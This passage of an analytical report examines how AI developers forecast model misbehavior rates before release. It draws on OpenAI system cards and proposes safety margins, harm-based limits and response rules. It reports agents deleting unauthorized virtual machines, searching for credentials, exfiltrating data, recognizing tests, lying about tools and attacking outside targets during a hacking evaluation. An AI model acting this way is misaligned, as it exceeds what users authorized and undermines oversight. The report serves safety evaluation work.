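For GPT-5.4, OpenAI treated its estimates primarily as a check for regressions, but it didn't define the "more substantial deterioration" that would have made it investigate further.

In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI called the method experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases" in the estimates. To learn what kinds of misbehavior had increased in the simulated coding tasks, its staff sorted the flagged runs by what the user had wanted and what the model had done wrong. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, and started acting when the user had only asked a question. Engineers can use these findings to decide what to fix even if the estimated rates are very inaccurate.

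By July, OpenAI had changed how it compared models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) compares a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5, so that flaws in the simulation would affect both models. OpenAI expected about the same amount of disallowed content overall, but about 40% more sexual content (0.07% of responses, up from 0.05%). It judged that the absolute rate was still low and that the model met its safety bar, but didn't give a number for that bar. It counted a change as significant if one that large would occur by chance less than 10% of the time. With 20 categories and no real changes, that test could still flag about two.

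For coding agents, OpenAI's simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe actions (level 3 on the scale described earlier) more often than GPT-5.5. In one real case, a user authorized the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it ran destructive cleanup on three others without asking. OpenAI judged that such behavior was still rare, so it released the model and advised users to supervise it during long tasks.

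OpenAI also saw increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the closest thing in these cards to a check of a forecast against real use, but it is a loose one because OpenAI gave no figures and some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

OpenAI didn't score its GPT-5.5 forecasts. It considered a fair comparison infeasible because it had changed the simulation so much since April, and it said it would prioritize such comparisons in future cards. The content-safety and alignment sections of the GPT-6 Astra card, published in September, contain no follow-up on the earlier forecasts for ChatGPT.

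Changes in measurement greatly affected the harassment estimates. In April, OpenAI estimated that 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 responses would violate its harassment policy. In July, it estimated 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when it simulated both models with the July method, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the apparent drop must come from the method. A limit of 50 per 100,000 would have blocked GPT-5.5 but not GPT-5.6 Sol. Any limit therefore has to be tied to a specific grader, and a developer that replaces the grader has to recalculate the limit.

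### Thirty-four flags against 73

When OpenAI simulated its staff's coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 severe flags over 54,218 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. OpenAI later did the same for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, on 50,319 tasks.

OpenAI reported the reductions as 53% and 36%, and the counts are large enough to estimate how far chance could have moved them. For two small counts, the logarithm of their ratio has a standard error of about:

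√(1/34 + 1/73) = 0.21

The ratio 34/73 is 0.47. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction on the logarithmic scale gives a 95% range of 0.31 to 0.70.

| New model | Severe flags | GPT-5.6 Sol's severe flags | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 73 | 53% | 30% to 69% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 42 | 66 | 36% | 6% to 57% |

So GPT-6 Astra almost certainly did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulation, but the true reduction could easily be a third or two-thirds rather than half. The evidence for GPT-6 Sol is much weaker. This calculation treats the two counts as independent. If some tasks prompted misbehavior in both models, the real ranges are a little narrower.

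The ranges cover only chance, and most published doubts are about other things. As described earlier, GPT-6 Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the model's card in *GPT-6 Astra* and found several of its claims about alignment unjustified. He thinks some behavior that OpenAI counts as better aligned may be a warning sign. OpenAI reports that the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed even more signs of recognizing tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he sees similar scores as a sign of decline.

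That argument is strongest for tests designed to provoke misbehavior. It applies less to the coding simulation, because voiced suspicion doesn't explain GPT-6 Astra's advantage there.

A total can also hide changes in opposite directions. GPT-6 Astra searched for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and GPT-6 Sol had more flags for exfiltration (sending data where it shouldn't go). A developer that looked only at the total would have missed both increases.

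Comparing each model only with the one before can also hide longer-term changes. GPT-5.6 Sol was worse than GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.5 because OpenAI changed its categories and tasks in between. Without a fixed limit, a developer could approve a long series of models, each about as good as the last, while the rate of misbehavior drifted upward.

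### A limit with a safety margin

The simplest rule is to release the model if the forecast is below the limit. This works badly when forecasts tend to be too low, as OpenAI's have been. A better rule multiplies the forecast by a safety margin first:

Release if forecast × margin ≤ limit

For GPT-5.4, multiplying each forecast by about 3.5 would have given enough margin in 19 of the 20 categories, all except calculator hacking. If the limit is 50 per 100,000 and the forecast is 20, the result is 70, which is over the limit, so the release has to wait or the model needs more safeguards. The highest forecast that passes under this rule is about 14.

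All 11 of OpenAI's release-day estimates for GPT-5.4 were below 50, so every category would have passed without a margin. In real use, harassment (63.4) and sexual content (110.2) exceeded 50. A 3.5× margin would have held up both. It would also have held up hate and violent wrongdoing, whose real rates were 39.0 and 15.9, so two of the four alarms would have been false.

The 3.5× margin comes from GPT-5.4's own outcomes, so this isn't an independent test. The errors for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are a fairer check. Across the nine categories tabulated earlier, the margin would have been enough in 16 of 18 cases. It would have been too small for GPT-5.2 on violent wrongdoing (4.0×) and self-harm (3.8×), two categories where a developer would especially want it to be enough.

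Even a margin that works 95% of the time will fail in about one category per release if there are 20 categories. A smaller margin makes sense for harmless annoyances and a larger one for serious misbehavior, but few developers have enough past errors to choose these margins precisely. If errors were independent, the next one would exceed the largest of 19 past errors about 5% of the time. But if each release provides only about three independent errors, as in the earlier example, it would take more than six releases to collect 19.

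When the forecast is zero, the developer should apply the margin to the upper limit from the rule of three, because zero times any margin is still zero. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier version of the simulation had underestimated that behavior by a factor of 21, so this result is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI has fixed the cause of that error.

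### Where the limit comes from

A limit of 50 per 100,000 might be too strict for one kind of misbehavior and far too loose for another. It should depend on how many responses the model will write and how much harm each case does. If *N* is the number of responses per month, *s* is the chance that a labeled response seriously harms someone, and *H* is the largest number of people harmed per month that the developer (or a regulator) will accept, then:

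Limit = *H* / (*N* × *s*)

Here are two examples with invented numbers:

| | Harassment | Unsafe help with self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per month (*N*) | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| Chance that a case does serious harm (*s*) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| People harmed per month (*H*) | 1,000 | 20 |
| Limit per 100,000 responses | 50 | 0.1 |

Most people will dislike choosing a value for *H*, but any developer that releases a model with a known rate of misbehavior has implicitly accepted one. The least certain number is *s*. Developers could estimate it by following up a sample of flagged conversations, but they usually can't see what happened to the users afterwards.

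The limit for self-harm is so low that simulation can't show whether a model meets it. With a 3.5× margin, the developer would have to replay more than 10 million conversations without finding a case. For such categories, the developer has to rely more on filters, targeted tests and what the product does after a response, such as directing the user to help.

The acceptable rate depends on exposure as much as on severity. If use doubles, the harassment limit falls to 25. If only 1% of users get the model, the formula allows a rate 100 times as high. That is too high, because limiting the release doesn't reduce the risk per response for the people who do get the model. A developer should therefore also set a maximum rate that applies however few people use the model.

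The same model may need separate limits for separate products. In September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and work across email, chat and other apps. OpenAI tested whether the agents remembered which permissions applied to which task. When it raised the number of intervening tasks from five to ten, the share of runs with a moderate violation rose from 8.6% to 19.7%, an increase that a forecast based on single tasks would have missed.

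Suppose the harassment forecast of 20 fails the rule because 20 × 3.5 is 70, which is over the limit. A filter that blocks half of all harassing replies would bring the 70 down to 35. This reduction counts only if the developer has tested the filter on this model's replies and the limit applies to what users see.

The developer could also release the model to a few users and count how often it misbehaves. If it misbehaves in 60 of 200,000 responses, the rate is 30 per 100,000, with a 95% range of about 22 to 38. That is under the limit, and the developer no longer needs the 3.5× margin because it has measured the rate instead of forecasting it. It still needs some allowance for differences between early and later users.

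OpenAI already releases models in stages inside the company. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that can block internal use of a model, followed by a period of restricted access before more staff can use it as a coding agent. It also paused work that didn't yet meet its new safeguards.

### How bank regulators respond to misses

Once a model is in use, its developer needs a plan for responding if the forecast is wrong. Bank regulators have had a rule for wrong forecasts since 1996, when the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for regulators, published its "traffic light" scheme. Each bank forecasts a daily trading loss that it should exceed on only one day in 100. Over 250 trading days, a bank with accurate forecasts should exceed them two or three times.

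The regulator counts how often it actually happened. Under the original rules, the bank's capital requirement was roughly its recent average loss forecast times a multiplier, and the multiplier depended on that count:

| Losses above the forecast in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance of at least this many if the forecasts are accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | – |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% |
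| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4.1% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% |

In the yellow zone, a bank can try to persuade its supervisor that its misses were bad luck, for instance because markets moved in a way no reasonable model would have predicted. The supervisor is less forgiving if the bank's data or calculations were wrong. In the red zone, the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty, raises the multiplier automatically and tells the bank to start fixing the model.

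The penalty grows in steps because more misses are stronger evidence that the forecasts are wrong. Five misses could well be bad luck, but ten almost certainly aren't. The green zone is lenient, though. If a bank's losses exceed its forecasts twice as often as they should, the bank still has a 44% chance of ending the year in green.

The scheme doesn't suit misbehavior forecasts in two ways. A bank has 250 tests a year, but a developer has only a few releases, and the forecast errors within each release tend to occur together. The scheme also ignores the size of each miss, so it would count a forecast that is off by a factor of 1.6 the same as one that is off by a factor of 21.

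Banks also face one penalty for two different problems, a bad risk model and a large risk. A developer should handle these separately. It should decide what to do about the released AI model based on whether the real rate of misbehavior is above the limit, and use the size of the miss to decide what to do about its next forecast.

| Forecast was too low by | Real rate is under the limit | Real rate is over the limit |
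|---|---|---|
| Less than 2× | Log and publish the miss | Fix or restrict the model |
| 2× to 5× | Also widen the next margin | Fix or restrict the model, and widen the next margin |
| More than 5× | Also find the cause before relying on the method again in that category | Restrict or roll back the model at once, and find the cause |

The cutoffs of 2× and 5× are judgment calls, and a developer with better forecasts should tighten them. The researchers registered revised forecasts for GPT-5.4 about six weeks after its release. Under these cutoffs, 15 of the 20 categories in those forecasts would fall in the first row. Extremism, emotional reliance, fabricated facts and claims of real-world experience would fall in the second, and calculator hacking in the third.

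A simple way to widen the margin is to set it to the largest underestimate in that category over the last three releases, with a minimum of 3.5. The margin for calculator hacking would then be 21, so with a limit of 50, the next forecast would have to be below 2.4. This is strict, but a developer can lower the margin by finding and fixing the cause of the underestimate. To show that the fix works, the developer can have the previous model replay its own conversations and compare the result with the real rate.

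OpenAI published this comparison for GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for dishonesty and similar behavior. A developer can make the comparison before a release, so it could also use the results to set the new model's margins. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that changes in what users asked accounted for an error of at most about 2.5× in any category. Multiplying that by the 1.5× median error gives a margin of about 3.8× for a typical dishonesty category. The margin would be larger for categories where the replay was less faithful.

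The table omits forecasts that were too high, because these don't endanger users. The developer should still log them, and large overestimates should count against its record. Otherwise, it could avoid every penalty by inflating its forecasts.

Rolling back a model can also do harm. The simulation suggests that users would face about twice as many severe actions overall if a developer withdrew GPT-6 Astra because it searches for credentials too often and gave them GPT-5.6 Sol instead. Adding a filter, changing the system prompt or switching off one tool will often be safer. The developer should check before the release that it can make these changes quickly.

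A response plan also needs a place to report what happened. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment. It came with six reports on unexpected or worrying behavior from the previous six months. Large forecast misses would fit well in such reports, because a rate far above the forecast is unexpected.

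### Telling a miss from bad luck

Before a developer widens a margin, it should check that the miss is real. Suppose it replays 200,000 conversations before a release and finds 4 cases of unsafe help with self-harm and 400 of lying about tools. After the release, it grades 200,000 real responses and finds 8 and 800. Both forecasts were too low by a factor of two.

If the true rate of unsafe help was the same in both samples, each of the 12 cases was equally likely to turn up in either one. A split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 would then happen 39% of the time. For lying about tools, a split of 800 to 400 would practically never happen by chance. The method used earlier for the severe flags gives these 95% ranges:

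| | Replay | Real use | Real rate divided by forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 4 | 8 | 2.0 | 0.6 to 6.6 |
| Lying about tools | 400 | 800 | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.3 |

The developer has learned that its simulation underestimates how often the model lies about tools, but it has learned very little about its self-harm forecast, which might have been too low by a factor of six or too high.

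More data would help only if it included more replays. Grading ten times as many real responses would narrow the range for self-harm only to about 0.7 to 5.5, because most of the uncertainty comes from having just 4 cases in the replay. If the developer also ran ten times as many replays and the rates stayed the same, the range would be 1.4 to 2.9, and the developer could conclude that the forecast was too low.

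OpenAI uses a similar check in the GPT-5.6 card. It plots each category's error against a funnel showing the range of errors that chance alone would usually produce. Most of the errors for disallowed content were consistent with chance, but several for dishonesty and similar behavior were not, so they probably came from flaws in the simulation. Real counts vary more than these calculations assume, because one user can produce many cases, so a developer should be slow to attribute a borderline result to the simulation.

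The developer should act on the model immediately to protect users, whether or not the forecast was flawed. Eight cases in 200,000 responses is 4 per 100,000, or 40 times the example limit of 0.1 per 100,000 for self-harm. Even the lowest rate reasonably compatible with eight cases is far above that limit.

### Should a model have to be predictable?

The rules described so far use forecasts to estimate harm. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed making predictability itself a condition of release. Similarly, the regulator in Chan's licensing scheme, discussed at the start, could block a model until its developer makes better predictions.

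The main argument for a predictability condition is that nobody can list every way a model might fail. A developer that keeps being surprised by behavior it measures will probably also be surprised by behavior it doesn't measure. Developers also currently lack a commercial reason to improve their forecasts, and the condition would give them one.

A release condition based on forecast accuracy is hard to write. If a regulator had required a median error below 2×, OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 would have passed, but so would a forecast that reused GPT-5.2's rates, which requires no understanding of the new model. If the regulator had instead required forecasts to be more accurate than the previous model's rates, OpenAI would have failed, although nothing in the results suggests that GPT-5.4 was unusually dangerous. Requiring accurate forecasts would also favor models that hardly change. If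 GPT-6 Astra really takes half as many severe actions as its predecessor, that improvement makes its behavior harder to predict from past rates.

If a developer changes how it measures misbehavior, its last forecasts can't be scored. A regulator would then have to count those forecasts as failed or require the developer to keep the old grader running for one more release. The second option seems better, because it takes only some computing power and doesn't discourage developers from improving their measurements.

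Predictability alone is not enough to justify release, because a harmful model can be perfectly predictable. A developer might correctly forecast that its model will give unsafe help with self-harm in 500 of every 100,000 responses. Predictability can still be used alongside a limit on the rate of misbehavior, which would block this model however accurate the forecast was.

Limits give developers a reason to forecast low, and the margin rule doesn't remove it. A developer that expects a rate of 20 could still register a forecast of 14 and pass, and an actual rate of 20 would then count as a minor miss under the response table.

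Making the consequences gradual would help. Instead of blocking the model outright, the rule could set the share of users who get it at first:

Initial share = limit / (forecast × margin), up to 100%

With an honest forecast of 20, the developer can release the model to 50/70, or 71%, of users, compared with 100% for a dishonest forecast of 14. Lying now gains the developer 29 percentage points for a few weeks instead of the whole release, so the developer has less reason to risk being caught by an auditor. Grave categories still need a hard limit and an auditor who can rerun the simulation, because gradual consequences would allow release to some users, and even a small share is too many.

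The most serious objection is that rates of ordinary misbehavior don't measure the risk of catastrophe. GPT-6 Astra received severe flags on 0.063% of simulated coding tasks. The UK AI Security Institute also gave it difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that the model attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 attempts (12%), for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 attempts.

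No forecast based on ordinary coding tasks would have predicted the 12%, because such tasks rarely put the model in that situation. Supporters of forecasting can reply that forecasts were never meant to replace tests like this one. A developer should need good results on both, so a good forecast shouldn't make up for a bad result on a dangerous-behavior test.

They can also reply that a bad forecasting record is informative even about catastrophes. If a developer's forecast of how often its model will misuse a browser tool is off by a factor of 21, outsiders have reason to doubt its assurances about rarer and more dangerous behavior. A good record is much weaker evidence that such assurances are reliable, since common behavior is easier to predict. Regulators could therefore require more outside testing and a slower release from developers that forecast badly, without relaxing any safety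 test for those that forecast well.
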